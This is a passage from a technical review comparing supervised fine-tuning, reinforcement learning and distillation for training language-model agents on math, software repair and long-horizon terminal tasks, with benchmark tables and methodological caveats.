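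Yuan and colleagues' method, MIFO, alternates between RL and SFT, as ReLIFT does, but its SFT steps train only on the tokens where the model is most uncertain and can't change the parameters that RL has changed most. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, alternating alone reached 34.0%. Adding the token selection raised this to 39.2%, freezing those parameters raised it to 38.4%, and doing both raised it to 40.0%. These gains support the idea that SFT overwrites what RL learned, although training on fewer tokens could also help by reducing overfitting.

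With the 7-billion-parameter model, MIFO and SRFT effectively tied, at 54.3% and 54.1%, but MIFO used only 1.5% as many teacher solutions and 20.4% as much RL data.

### Where RL adds most and least

RL's lead over SFT, shown in the table in percentage points, depends on the kind of test. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the baseline is the SFT model that copied long reasoning.

| Test | 7-billion-parameter model, Ma and colleagues | 14-billion-parameter model, Huan and colleagues |
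|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | −5.8 | +3.7 |
| AIME 2025 | −8.0 | +1.0 |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | −4.0 | +8.8 |
| MATH, 500 problems | +0.9 | +2.8 |
| GPQA | +13.6 | +1.8 |
| Programming | +2.8 (HumanEval) | +18.7 (LiveCodeBench) |
| Following instructions | not reported | +27.7 |

RL's largest leads over SFT are on tasks unlike the mathematics problems in training. On instruction following, RL scored only 0.8 points above the base model, so nearly all of its lead came from SFT scoring below the base model. On LiveCodeBench, part of the lead came from RL scoring well above the base model.

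The 8,192-token limit on answer length probably inflates RL's lead on GPQA for the smaller model. The SFT model's answers averaged 6,547 tokens, so many must have reached the limit or come close, while the RL model's averaged 1,881. The SFT model scored 26.5%, about what guessing among four options would give.

SFT and RL gave similar results on the MATH problems, where both models scored about 85% or more after either kind of training. On harder competition problems, SFT was better for the smaller model and RL for the larger one. Ma and colleagues' result on problems that the model had never solved suggests one reason, which is that a model that rarely succeeds may learn more from a strong teacher's solutions than from a reward it rarely receives.

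RL's gain over the base model varies even more. On AIME 2024, RL raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 16.4% to 21.1% and the 14-billion-parameter model's from 13.0% to 55.7%. The two started with similar scores, so accuracy before training is a poor predictor of how much RL will improve a model. The larger model is from a newer generation, and its pretraining data may have included more long-form reasoning for RL to bring out. Huan and colleagues also allowed it 16,000 tokens per attempt during training. Neither study tested which of these differences mattered.

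## Software repair agents

A software repair agent runs dozens of commands before the project's tests check its repair, whereas a model solving a mathematics or short programming problem writes one answer and gets the result immediately.

*SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the scoring works. When the agent submits, the evaluation software applies its changes to the original project and runs two sets of tests. The first set, which the agent never sees, fails on the broken code and has to pass after the repair. The second set passed before the repair and has to keep passing, which catches repairs that break something else. The attempt succeeds only if every test passes. Most successful attempts in the paper's training data took 20 to 60 turns, and the success rate fell as attempts got longer.

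Most of the results below come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues, and its scores should be read with caution. In February 2026, an audit by OpenAI, which had curated the set, found flawed tests and signs that models had seen some of the problems in training. *SWE-Lego* (Tao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also reports that test environments released before September 3, 2025 may contain the later change that fixed the bug, which lets an agent find the repair by searching the project's Git history. The paper's 32-billion-parameter agent scored 57.6% when it could do this and 52.6% in corrected environments. Flawed tests should affect two versions of the same model about equally, so they distort the gap between versions less than the scores themselves. But leaks and training exposure can favor one system over another.

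### From filtered attempts to RL

In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues at the cloud company Nebius trained Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a 72-billion-parameter model, in stages without a teacher model. Before training, it solved only 11.4% of SWE-bench Verified, mainly because it kept writing badly formatted commands.

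Training started with filtered fine-tuning. The model made ten attempts at each of 7,249 training tasks, and 6,548 attempts, about 9%, passed the tests. The model trained on these once, skipping any turn whose command had caused a formatting error.

They then ran more than 100 iterations of RL with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards attempts with an advantage of zero and gives every token equal weight, so longer attempts count for more. Each iteration compared ten new attempts per problem. The reward was 1 for passing the tests and 0 for failing, minus a penalty for long attempts:

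$$\text{penalty} = \frac{\text{turns} - L}{T_{\max} - L} \quad \text{if turns} \ge L$$

$L$ is the length at which the penalty starts and $T_{\max}$ is the maximum number of turns. The penalty is 1 at $T_{\max}$, so a successful repair that takes every turn earns no more reward than a quick failure.

The RL had two stages. The first allowed 65,000 tokens of context. The second allowed 131,000 tokens and twice as many turns, and left out problems that the model usually solved or had never solved. The table also shows results on two monthly sets that Golubev and colleagues kept out of training, both from SWE-rebench, a collection of GitHub tasks.

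| Stage | SWE-bench Verified, pass@1 | SWE-bench Verified, pass@10 | SWE-rebench May, pass@1 | SWE-rebench June, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.4% | 31.0% | 14.5% | 14.6% |
| Filtered fine-tuning | 20.5% | 43.0% | 22.5% | 21.0% |
| RL, first stage | 35.7% | 54.6% | 36.5% | 31.2% |
| RL, second stage | 39.0% | 58.4% | 35.0% | 31.7% |
| Recovered share of filtered fine-tuning | 33% | 44% | 39% | 37% |

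Filtered fine-tuning recovered about a third of the full gain on SWE-bench Verified. The shares on the two monthly sets were similar, so training exposure is unlikely to explain the result. However, Golubev and colleagues tested the two middle stages with a shorter context than the other two. Measured against the first RL stage, which had the same context limit as filtered fine-tuning, the share on SWE-bench Verified is 37%.

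These shares compare filtered fine-tuning alone with filtered fine-tuning followed by RL, so they don't show how far RL would have gone from the untrained model. The filtered stage also sampled attempts only once, while RL sampled new ones at every iteration. Expert iteration might have recovered more, but the study didn't include it.

RL also raised pass@10 by 15.4 points over the filtered model. In Yue and colleagues' mathematics experiments, base models caught up with their RL versions only after tens or hundreds of attempts, so ten attempts are too few to tell whether the filtered model would catch up here.

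Golubev and colleagues report that discarding attempts that run out of context, a common practice in RL, can make agents get stuck in loops more often. In their runs, the agent was often looping in these attempts, and if RL never trains on them, nothing lowers the probability of looping. Filtered fine-tuning can't penalize loops either, because it discards every failed attempt.

A software upgrade in the middle of training caused another problem by stopping the model from sampling its less probable tokens. Scores rose at first, fell after 5 to 10 iterations, and recovered once the researchers restored the original sampling. The RL update assumes that attempts are sampled according to the model's own probabilities, which was no longer true after the upgrade.

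### Filtering by rubric

A test suite accepts any attempt that ends in a working repair, including one that wasted ten turns on avoidable errors. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, a study from ETH Zurich and ByteDance dated April 2026, added a judge that chooses between actions while the attempt is under way:

1. At each turn, the model proposes several possible actions.
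2. The judge, another language model, scores each action on four equally weighted criteria: following a recommended workflow, gaining useful information, planning from what the agent already knows, and avoiding careless errors.
3. The software runs the action with the highest score, and the model proposes actions for the next turn.
4. If the finished repair passes the tests, the attempt goes into the training set.

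In a second version, the judge compares continuations of five or seven turns, including command output. This makes differences in quality easier to see, but bad habits can persist for several turns before the judge can reject them.

Huang and colleagues trained a 36-billion-parameter model on 500 attempts collected in each way and tested it on SWE-bench Verified. They repeated part of the experiment with a stronger starting model that had already been fine-tuned on data including 500 attempts by Claude Opus 4.

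| Training attempts | Weaker starting model | Stronger starting model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 48.0% |
| Filtered by tests only | 36.6% | 46.8% |
| Judge picks from 3 actions, then tests | 39.3% | 50.6% |
| Judge picks from 5 actions, then tests | 42.6% | not reported |
| Judge picks from 3 continuations of 7 turns, then tests | 40.2% | not reported |
| Judge picks from 3 continuations of 5 turns, then tests | 40.5% | not reported |

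With 500 test tasks, the standard error of the difference between two scores near 40% is about 3 points. Only the best version's 6-point lead over tests alone is about two standard errors, but the judge helped in all five comparisons. The trained agents also improved in ways the tests can't measure. With the judge picking from five actions, the share of tasks with an avoidable error fell from 32.7% to 27.8%, and the average attempt fell from 35.2 to 32.0 turns.

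Within each column of the table, the models trained with tests alone and with the judge share a starting point, a pool of tasks and a number of training attempts. They differ in computation, because the judge's version samples several actions per turn and also runs the judge. Huang and colleagues point out that the judge can be weaker than the model it guides, since it solves only 43% of the tasks itself. But the judge sees the correct repair, and knowing which lines to change makes its job much easier, so some of the gain may come from information about the solution.

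Filtering by tests alone raised the weaker starting model's score by 8.6 points. The stronger model's score fell by 1.2 points, which Huang and colleagues attribute to normal fluctuation near the model's upper limit. They didn't run outcome RL, so we can't calculate from their results what share of its gain filtering recovers.

### Fine-tuning, RL and both

In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (September 2026), Mohsin, Kim and colleagues ran the experiment missing from the Nebius study. They applied RL both directly to a 30-billion-parameter coding model and to a fine-tuned version of it. The training data came from 230 issues in SWE-bench Verified, and they tested on the other 270.

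Their fine-tuning is closer to filtered fine-tuning than to copying a teacher. It used 5,061 examples from the model's own attempts, many of them guided by search procedures that determine when it tries another file or kind of repair. Each example got a weight of 1.0, 0.6 or 0.25 depending on how strong the evidence was that the repair worked, with extra weight for exploration and for short attempts.

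Their RL rewarded more than the final result. The agent had to write a test along with each repair, and the software created faulty variants of the repair to see whether the test caught them. The reward was

$$R = 3.0\,\text{correct} + 1.0\,\text{test quality} + 0.4\,\text{edit placement} + 0.2\,\text{process}$$

The last three terms together can differ by at most 2.6 between two attempts, so a correct repair always receives a higher reward than an incorrect one.

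| Test | Before training | Fine-tuning only | RL only | Fine-tuning, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 270 issues | 31.9% | 35.2% | 35.9% | 43.0% |
| SWE-PolyBench | 20.4% | 24.2% | 23.8% | 31.8% |
| SWE-bench Pro, 731 issues | 2.3% | 15.7% | 15.5% | 20.2% |

Fine-tuning alone and RL alone gave almost the same scores on all three tests. Starting from the same untrained model, fine-tuning gained 83% as much as RL alone on the 270 issues and slightly more than RL alone on the other two tests. Compared with fine-tuning followed by RL, it gained 30%, 33% and 75% as much. The 30% is close to the Nebius figure, which was also measured against fine-tuning followed by RL. A share of one third therefore doesn't mean that RL alone would have gained three times as much as filtering.

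Combining fine-tuning with RL gained 11.1 points on SWE-bench Verified and 11.4 on SWE-PolyBench, more than the sums of their separate gains, which were 7.3 and 7.2. This is perhaps because RL improves a model faster when it already behaves sensibly over many turns. On SWE-bench Pro, the combination gained less than the sum, perhaps because both kinds of training fixed the same basic faults. The untrained model had a formatting or context-length error in 39.4% of its attempts on that benchmark, and fine-tuning cut this to 25.7%.

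In a control run that started from the fine-tuned model, GRPO with a reward only for correct repairs reached 39.6% on the 270 issues. Fine-tuning contributed 3.3 points of the total 11.1-point gain, outcome RL added 4.4, and the additional rewards, mostly for tests that catch faulty repairs, added the last 3.4.

Those additional rewards were meant to help the agent choose among its own repairs. Before training, at least one of the agent's eight attempts was correct on 46.7% of the issues, but it picked a correct one on 33.5%, hardly better than the 31.9% it solved with a single attempt. After fine-tuning and RL, at least one of the eight was correct on 60.7% of the issues, and the agent picked a correct one on 50.5%.

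The sizes of the smaller gains are uncertain, since a score on 270 issues has a standard error of nearly 3 points. Mohsin and colleagues had also studied the model's failures on all 500 issues before designing the method, so they had already seen the 270 test issues, although the model had not been trained on them. The method also improved scores on the other two test sets, which don't have this problem.

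### Copying a stronger agent

With a strong teacher, SFT alone has improved repair agents much more than filtering their own attempts has. Three projects trained their main models without RL and tested them on SWE-bench Verified.

| System | Teacher | Teacher attempts used | Student's parameters | Standard score | With more computation per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Dev | DeepSeek-V3 | about 17,000 | 7 billion | 22.8% | 23.4% (75 turns instead of 30) |
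| SWE-Dev | DeepSeek-V3 | about 17,000 | 32 billion | 34.0% | 36.6% (75 turns instead of 30) |
| SWE-Lego | Qwen3-Coder-480B | about 18,000 | 8 billion | 42.2% | 49.6% (picking from 16 attempts) |
| SWE-Lego | Qwen3-Coder-480B | about 18,000 | 32 billion | 52.6% | 58.8% (picking from 16 attempts) |
| SWE-Hero | Qwen3-Coder-480B | about 313,000 | 7 billion | 52.7% | up to 7.9 points more |
| SWE-Hero | Qwen3-Coder-480B | about 313,000 | 14 billion | 60.8% | up to 7.9 points more |
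| SWE-Hero | Qwen3-Coder-480B | about 313,000 | 32 billion | 62.2% | up to 4.5 points more |

*SWE-Dev* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) found that the smaller student model scored 13.0% after training on 574 teacher attempts and 22.8% after training on 16,639 attempts that had not been checked with tests. A student of the same size scored 21.2% after training on only 2,300 attempts that had passed tests, so checking the attempts nearly made up for having far fewer.

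The paper also compares copying successes with two offline RL methods, KTO and OREO, which learn from a fixed collection of good and bad attempts. Copying 2,000 successful attempts gave 18.0%, while KTO and OREO gave 17.2% and 17.0% with 1,800. Adding failures didn't help, but this is weak evidence about outcome RL because some of the failures came from the teacher, whereas in outcome RL a model learns from its own latest failures.

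For SWE-Lego, Tao and colleagues combined 18,409 real tasks with 13,710 made by inserting bugs into working projects. They modified ordinary SFT by excluding from the loss any turns in which the teacher had made an error, such as a malformed command, while keeping those turns in the context. They also ordered training from short attempts to long ones. Together, these two changes raised the smaller student's score from 39.4% to 42.2% and the larger one's from 48.8% to 52.6%.

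Adding about 4,000 attempts in which the teacher found the right files but not the right repair raised the smaller student's score by 1.2 points. Although these attempts failed, they still show how to locate a bug.

Tao and colleagues trained a verifier on 5,000 successful and 13,000 failed attempts to predict whether an attempt succeeded, "yes" or "no", and used it to choose among 16 attempts. On the smaller student's attempts, it reached 49.6%, compared with 44.0% for an older verifier with a different design, whose results got worse as the number of attempts grew.

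Building an environment where each project's code runs is the most expensive part of collecting data. Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) avoided this in the first stage of *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO*, called SWE-Zero, by letting the teacher read and edit files but not run the code. This let them use two teacher attempts at each of 150,000 tasks, many from projects that are hard to set up automatically. They did not check these repairs with tests. In the second stage, SWE-Hero, the student copied about 13,000 attempts in which the teacher could run code, including failed ones.

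The 32-billion-parameter student scored 57.5% after the first stage and 62.2% after the second. Training it on the second set alone gave 55.7%, so the unchecked attempts added 6.5 points. They helped more on a test with several programming languages, raising the score from 30.8% to 44.1%, even though all the training tasks were in Python.

The teacher scored 69.6% on SWE-bench Verified, 7.4 points above its best student. Ludwig and colleagues say the teacher limits what their students can do. As with imitation in mathematics, the students also benefit from any RL that the teacher's developers used. None of the three projects had the teacher correct the student's own attempts. In experiments by Li and colleagues and by Lauffer and colleagues, such corrections gave repair agents about 4 to 6 points over plain copying.

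Picking the best attempt remains difficult for these agents. With 16 attempts per task, Ludwig and colleagues' verifiers scored about 15 points below pass@16, the share of tasks that at least one of the 16 attempts solves, and the gap widened with more attempts.

### RL after a strong teacher

SWE-Master measures how much RL improves a student model that has already learned to imitate strong teachers. Song, Huang and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which solved fewer than 10% of the tasks. Two teachers, MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4.6, attempted each training task 3 to 12 times. The researchers kept only the successful attempts at tasks the teachers sometimes failed, which left about 12,600. The student reached 57.8% after imitating these attempts and 61.4% after RL with real test results.

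If the untrained model scored between 0 and 10%, imitation accounts for 93–94% of the total gain. RL added 3.6 points, or 18 of 500 tasks, which is only slightly more than the standard error of the difference. At Nebius, RL added 18.5 points to a model that had learned only from its own filtered attempts. RL probably adds less after a model has imitated a strong teacher, but the two projects also differ in model, tasks and RL recipe, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to the teacher.

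SWE-Master also shows how much selection can add after both stages. At least one of eight attempts succeeded on 76.2% of the tasks, and a language model that predicted the test results without running any code picked a successful attempt on 70.8%.

### RL without a teacher, and comparisons between systems

DeepSWE is the main example of RL without teacher attempts. According to a comparison by Golubev and colleagues, it raised Qwen3-32B from 23.0% to 42.2%. In the same comparison, SkyRL-Agent-14B, also trained without a teacher, rose only from 18.0% to 21.6%. Teacher-free RL can produce large gains in software repair, but it doesn't do so reliably.

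The larger SWE-Lego model, trained by imitation, scored 10 points higher than DeepSWE, trained with RL. Both started from Qwen3-32B, but the gap can't be attributed to the training method alone, because the two systems trained on different tasks, SWE-Lego had a 480-billion-parameter teacher, and DeepSWE's published score predates the corrected test environments. When each system chose from 16 attempts, they scored nearly the same, 59.0% for DeepSWE and 58.8% for SWE-Lego, although they used different verifiers.

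The comparisons in this section differ in how much they hold fixed:

| Comparison | Held fixed | Not held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Golubev and colleagues, stage by stage | starting model, agent software | context length at test time, number of attempts |
| Huang and colleagues, tests against rubric | starting model, task pool, 500 training attempts | computation, access to the correct repair |
| Mohsin and colleagues, fine-tuning against RL | starting model, agent software, test issues | computation, extra rewards in RL |
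| Song, Huang and colleagues, before and after RL | starting model, test issues | RL adds training as well as a new method |
| DeepSWE against SWE-Lego | starting model | teacher, training tasks, test environment |

Differences in agent software can change scores as much as a training method does. In Golubev and colleagues' list of systems, the untrained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct scores 6.4%, 7.0% or 14.3%, depending on which project measured it. The labels in such lists can also be misleading. Tao and colleagues and Ludwig and colleagues list SWE-Dev as an RL system, although its headline scores seem to come from imitating teacher attempts, and its offline RL runs did worse than imitation.

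## Tasks of dozens to hundreds of turns

Software repair agents usually finish within dozens of turns, but some jobs, such as reproducing a research paper, take hundreds. A longer task gives an agent trained by imitation more time to drift away from its examples. Outcome RL avoids this drift, but it gives only one reward at the end, so a longer task yields less information about each step.

### An agent that is right 95% of the time

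If an agent has a 95% chance of acting correctly on each turn, independent of the other turns, and one wrong action ruins the attempt, its chance of success over $T$ turns is $0.95^T$.

| Turns | Attempts that succeed | Attempts needed per success | Groups of eight with both successes and failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 3 | 97% |
| 50 | 8% | 13 | 47% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 169 | 5% |
| 200 | 0.004% | 28,500 | 0.03% |

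With a reward of 1 or 0, GRPO gets a signal from nearly every group at 20 turns, but from only one in twenty at 100 turns. The result of one attempt carries about 0.94 bits of information at 20 turns and 0.05 bits at 100, which is 90 times less per turn. A failed 100-turn attempt contains about 95 correct actions, and GRPO lowers the probability of all of them along with the five mistakes.

SFT provides a target for every turn, however long the task is. But the 95% figure applies throughout a task only if the agent acts as well on turn 90 as on turn 5, and drift prevents this. If its per-turn accuracy fell to 90% in the second half of a 100-turn task, its success rate would fall from 0.6% to 0.04%.

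Small improvements per turn make a large difference on long tasks. An agent that is right on 99% of its turns solves 37% of 100-turn tasks, about as often as the 95% agent solves 20-turn tasks. Imitation that makes each turn more reliable can therefore give outcome RL enough successes to learn from. Real agents can recover from many mistakes, so their success rates fall more slowly than those in the table.

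### When the final reward stops helping

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* that outcome RL can stall on tasks beyond a certain length, while SFT still learns them. In their task, the model gets a starting state and a list of $L$ operations. It has to apply the operations in order and write down each new state. The reward is 1 if the last state is correct and 0 otherwise.

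The model is a one-layer transformer that can already carry out any single operation. It only has to learn which operation to look up at each step, and at first it pays equal attention to all of them. With $d$ possible states and a constant $C_B$ that depends on the pretrained part of the model, the results are:

- If $L$ is at most $C_B$, outcome RL learns the task in a number of updates that grows polynomially with $d$.
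- If $L$ is more than $2C_B$, the success rate starts at about $1/d$, the same as random guessing. While attention stays close to uniform, the gradient for each pair of positions is at most

$$\widetilde{O}\!\left(\frac{1}{L_{\max}}\right)\, d^{-\Omega(L)}$$

- From the same starting point, SFT learns the task for every length from 2 up to a power of $\log d$.

$L_{\max}$ is the longest task in the setup, and $\Omega(L)$ means that the exponent grows at least in proportion to $L$, so the bound shrinks exponentially with length. Some attempts still earn a reward, but almost all of these are lucky guesses that provide no information about which operation to look up. SFT avoids the problem because it trains on the correct state after every step.

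The assumptions are strong. The operations must form a finite non-abelian simple group, in which order matters, and applying them in a wrong order must almost never give the right result. The proofs hold as $d$ goes to infinity and use exact gradients rather than sampled estimates. The model uses only position to decide where to look, so a wrong state doesn't affect which operation it looks up next. An imitator therefore can't drift in this task, and the theorem covers only the weakening of the reward. The theorem also assumes a model that starts with no ability to combine steps, while most real agents start with some.

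Adding shorter tasks to the training set lets outcome RL get past the barrier. Huang, Wen and colleagues consider a mixture in which each length is $R$ times the one before. After the model masters one length, it has to wait before it makes visible progress on the next. With large gaps between lengths, the wait grows like $d^{\,C_B-1}$, apart from factors that both cases share. With a constant $R$ of at least 2, it grows no faster than

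$$d^{\left(1-\frac{C_B}{C_B+R}\right)C_B-1}$$

For $C_B = 4$ and $R = 2$, the exponents are 3 and 1/3. The same contrast appeared in models trained to multiply numbers of different lengths. With a smooth range of lengths, the models progressed steadily from easy to hard problems, but with large gaps between lengths, progress on the hard problems stalled for long periods.

### The same game at three lengths

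In *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*, Men, Jin and colleagues (2026) varied task length under controlled conditions. They trained small language models from scratch to play a crafting game, in which an agent combines items in the right order to make a target item. Short tasks need 1 to 5 steps, medium ones 6 to 8, and long ones 9 to 20.

They built three starting models from data with different shares of careless play, in which the player chooses items without working out a plan. They then trained versions of each model on tasks of a single length, one using GRPO with a reward of 1 for making the target item and another using on-policy distillation from a strong teacher. The table gives each model's average success rate over all three lengths.

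| Share of careless approaches in pretraining | Before | GRPO on short tasks | GRPO on middle tasks | GRPO on long tasks | Distillation on short tasks | Distillation on middle tasks | Distillation on long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3% | 79.4% | 79.0% | 79.2% | 77.6% | 77.9% | 78.2% |
| Half | 26.1% | 36.2% | 39.6% | 38.5% | 42.7% | 41.4% | 41.3% |
| Two thirds | 15.2% | 22.6% | 14.9% | 13.6% | 33.6% | 34.1% | 33.8% |

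Training the weakest model with GRPO on short tasks improved its performance by 7.4 points, while training it on middle-length or long tasks slightly hurt performance. Distillation improved it by 18 to 19 points at every length. We would expect this if the final reward becomes less useful as tasks get longer but feedback on each token doesn't.

The middle row does not fully fit that explanation. There, GRPO gained 12.3 points from long tasks and 10.0 from short ones, although the model had solved only 0.9% of long tasks before training. The weakest model had solved none. Long tasks seem to stop GRPO from working mainly when the model almost never succeeds, which also fits the finding that GRPO's early updates left the parameters unchanged in the hardest setting.

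Even with a strong teacher, distillation left the weakest model solving only about 5% of long tasks.

#### Ways of working and facts

Men and colleagues distinguish between planning patterns and planning knowledge. A pattern is a general way of working, such as naming the target, recalling its recipe, checking which ingredients are available and then acting. Knowledge is the recipes themselves. Every training task pushes the model toward the same good pattern, but the model can learn a recipe only from tasks that use it.

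They conclude that GRPO and distillation are good at making an existing pattern more common, while SFT is better for teaching knowledge. The first row of the table fits this view. That model had seen only good patterns, and neither GRPO nor distillation improved it, although it still failed about a fifth of its attempts. But the row doesn't show whether SFT would have helped.

Distillation can also make a student worse at tasks it could already do. In one experiment, the student and teacher had learned different recipes for the same items. For example, the student might make wool from water, grass seed and a lamb, while the teacher used water, cotton seed and spinning. After distillation, the student succeeded far less often on familiar tasks and did not fully learn the teacher's recipes.

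#### Why pass@k misleads on long tasks

On long tasks, pass@k can wrongly suggest that training has taught a new ability. Before training, the weakest model solved none of the long crafting tasks in eight attempts. After distillation on short tasks, it solved 8.3% of them at least once. Men and colleagues argue that the model may already have had the necessary recipes and patterns but combined them too rarely to succeed in eight attempts.

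For example, suppose a nine-step task requires a good pattern at every step, and the model has a 50% chance of using one at each step. It succeeds in 0.2% of attempts, and its pass@8 is 1.6%. If training raises that chance to 90%, the model succeeds in 39% of attempts, and its pass@8 is 98%. Pass@8 rises by 96 points even though training only made an existing behavior more common.

This argument shows that pass@8 can mislead, but it doesn't prove that the crafting models already had the ability. Sampling thousands of attempts from the untrained model would be a better test.

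For the model with half careless data, training on long tasks with distillation gave a higher average success rate than training with GRPO (41.3% against 38.5%), but a lower pass@8 (46.4% against 54.7%). Men and colleagues attribute this to distillation making the student's attempts less varied.

### Copying long attempts

Imitation can teach long tasks if the examples are long enough. When Men and colleagues pretrained a model on all their short and medium-length examples but no long ones, it solved 2.7% of long tasks at least once in eight attempts. Adding 5% of the long examples raised this to 11.5%, and adding half raised it to 78.5%. Practice on the individual steps wasn't enough for the model to combine them into long plans.

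The content of the examples also mattered more as tasks got longer. Models that copied a written plan, including how each action would change the available items, beat models that copied only the actions by 9 points on short tasks, 39 on medium-length ones and 46 on long ones.

*Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (Dang, Just and Jia, October 2026) tests how much of each example to use when training a model for real terminal tasks. Dang, Just and Jia trained an 8-billion-parameter model on attempts by DeepSeek-V3.2, a stronger model. They cut the same set of attempts after about 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens, then tested each trained model eight times on each task in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks.

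| Tokens kept from each example | Training time | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved at least six times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 10.2 hours | 78 | 24 | 4 |
| 8,000 | 21.7 hours | 97 | 25 | 8 |
| 12,000 | 35.4 hours | 111 | 29 | 9 |
| 16,000 | 50.8 hours | 110 | 26 | 9 |

Performance improved up to 12,000 tokens and then leveled off. With short examples, models tended to stop before the task was done. With the longest ones, they tended to continue unnecessarily, and the average successful attempt grew from 10.8 to 12.7 turns.

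Dang and colleagues attribute the plateau to a trade-off. Longer examples show the student how to verify its work and recover from errors. But late in a task the possible histories are more varied, so the same number of examples covers them less well.

A more selective procedure trained first on short prefixes, then only on the later parts to which the partly trained model assigned the highest probability. At 16,000 tokens, this raised the number of successful attempts from 110 to 126. Using only half of the long data still gave 122 successes and cut training time by 23%. The gain fits earlier evidence that student models learn best from text close to what they would write themselves.

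These experiments varied how much of each example the student copied. They didn't vary the length of the test tasks or include RL. Successful attempts averaged only 11 to 13 turns, so the best cutoff may be different for tasks that take hundreds.

#### Attempts that don't fit in memory

*KLong* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used examples far longer than the model's context window, the amount of text it can read at once. The 106-billion-parameter agent has to read a machine-learning paper and write code that reproduces it. The main test, PaperBench, contains 20 such papers. A judge model scores the code against a detailed list of requirements written with the papers' authors.

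For training, the teacher model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, generated thousands of long attempts at similar tasks. Liu, Ma and colleagues split each attempt into overlapping pieces that fit in the context window. Each piece began with the task description and the part where the teacher read the paper, so the student always had this information.

A model that had already had general SFT scored 38.6, and further SFT on these pieces raised its score to 55.9. The teacher scored 69.8. The average attempt grew from 115 turns to 733 and from 1.5 hours to 8.9. Some of the gain may come from working longer, since the study has no control that makes the earlier model continue for the same time.

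### Partial credit for the final result

When nearly every attempt fails, a reward of 1 or 0 gives a near miss the same score as a hopeless attempt. Several recent projects therefore give partial credit based on the final result.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *T1*, a report from September 2026, trained a model with 122 billion parameters to work in a Linux command line. A program checks each task with several separate tests. The reward is

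$$r = \frac{P}{20}$$

where $P$ is the number of tests that pass. The agent gets credit for the number of tests passed, not the fraction, so passing 10 of 20 tests earns 0.5 and passing 2 of 4 earns 0.1. Yang and colleagues designed harder tasks to have more tests and wanted progress on them to count for more. The typical task has four tests, so solving it completely earns only 0.2.

This is a graded outcome reward, although the paper calls it a "dense process reward". The agent receives it once, after its last action, and it depends only on the final state of the files and programs, not on the individual steps.

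The table compares the same model at three stages. The SFT examples came from a form of rejection sampling. Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 tasks) and Terminal-Bench Hard (100 tasks) count only fully solved tasks, while Long-Horizon Terminal-Bench (46 tasks) gives partial credit.

| Test | Base | SFT | SFT, then RL | SFT's share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 43.8% | 49.4% | 64.0% | 28% |
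| Terminal-Bench Hard | 20.0% | 28.3% | 38.0% | 46% |
| Long-Horizon Terminal-Bench | 18.9 | 23.6 | 27.9 | 52% |

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the SFT model solved about 5 more tasks than the base model, and the RL model solved another 13. The RL model's 64.0% is the highest score among checkpoints tested every ten steps on the same benchmark, so it probably overstates the gain from RL. Between steps 20 and 60, the checkpoints scored between 55.1% and 57.3%.

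An earlier run with a reward of 1 or 0 reached only 47.2% and never caught up with SFT. Partial credit may not explain the difference, because the earlier run also started from the base model instead of the SFT model, trained on different tasks and lacked a technique that kept sampling and training consistent. Yang and colleagues say they haven't yet run a test that changes only the reward.

#### A critic instead of a group

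Yang and colleagues used PPO with a critic, a separate full-size model that predicts the final reward. They computed an action's advantage as the final reward minus the critic's prediction just before that action. Suppose the critic predicts 0.30 at the start and 0.45 after the agent finds the cause of a fault. If the final reward is 0.35, the actions up to that discovery get an advantage of +0.05 and the later ones get −0.10. GRPO would give all of them the same advantage.

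PPO also needs only one attempt per task, so each update can cover 512 different tasks. GRPO needs several attempts per task and has to wait for the slowest one in the group. When Yang and colleagues tried GRPO with the same reward and hardware budget, its reward showed no trend, and it scored 51.7% at both step 10 and step 20, while PPO reached 56.2% by step 10. But two checkpoints from one run are too few to tell how GRPO would have done with more training.

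Long tasks create other problems that a better reward can't solve. To avoid waiting for slow attempts, the software started about 560 attempts per update and kept the first 512 to finish. The cancelled attempts were disproportionately on hard tasks, so the model got less practice on the tasks where partial credit should help most. In one run, the agent failed 98.3% of the time when it tried to fully summarize its own history. It then repeated work it had already done, and the average attempt grew from 22 to 30 turns.

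The final model also took more turns than the SFT model, averaging 94.4 compared with 31.5 in one analysis of Terminal-Bench 2.1, although attempts during training averaged only about 21. Most of the RL gain was on medium tasks, where the success rate rose from 58% to 78%. On hard tasks, SFT had raised the success rate from 20% to 30%, and RL raised it only to 33%.

#### Scores from a judge and from fixed criteria

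Liu, Ma and colleagues also applied outcome RL after SFT, using a judge model's score for the reproduced code as the reward. A full attempt can take more than 12 hours, so they trained in stages with time limits of two, four and six hours. The PaperBench score was 55.9 after SFT and rose to 57.3, 58.7 and 62.6 over the three stages. SFT accounted for 72% of the total gain over the earlier model.

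Later stages had both a longer time limit and more training, so the rising scores don't show that the longer limit caused the improvement. RL helped less on other tasks, raising the SWE-bench Verified score from 60.8% to 62.8% and the number of Terminal-Bench Hard tasks solved from 7 to 8 out of 48.

Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, ran SFT and then RL on the same 363 tasks, using the same 122-billion-parameter base model as T1. The tasks are office work with several tools, such as spreadsheets, calendars and browsers, and successful attempts usually take 30 to 40 turns. For SFT, they used 3,000 high-scoring attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6.

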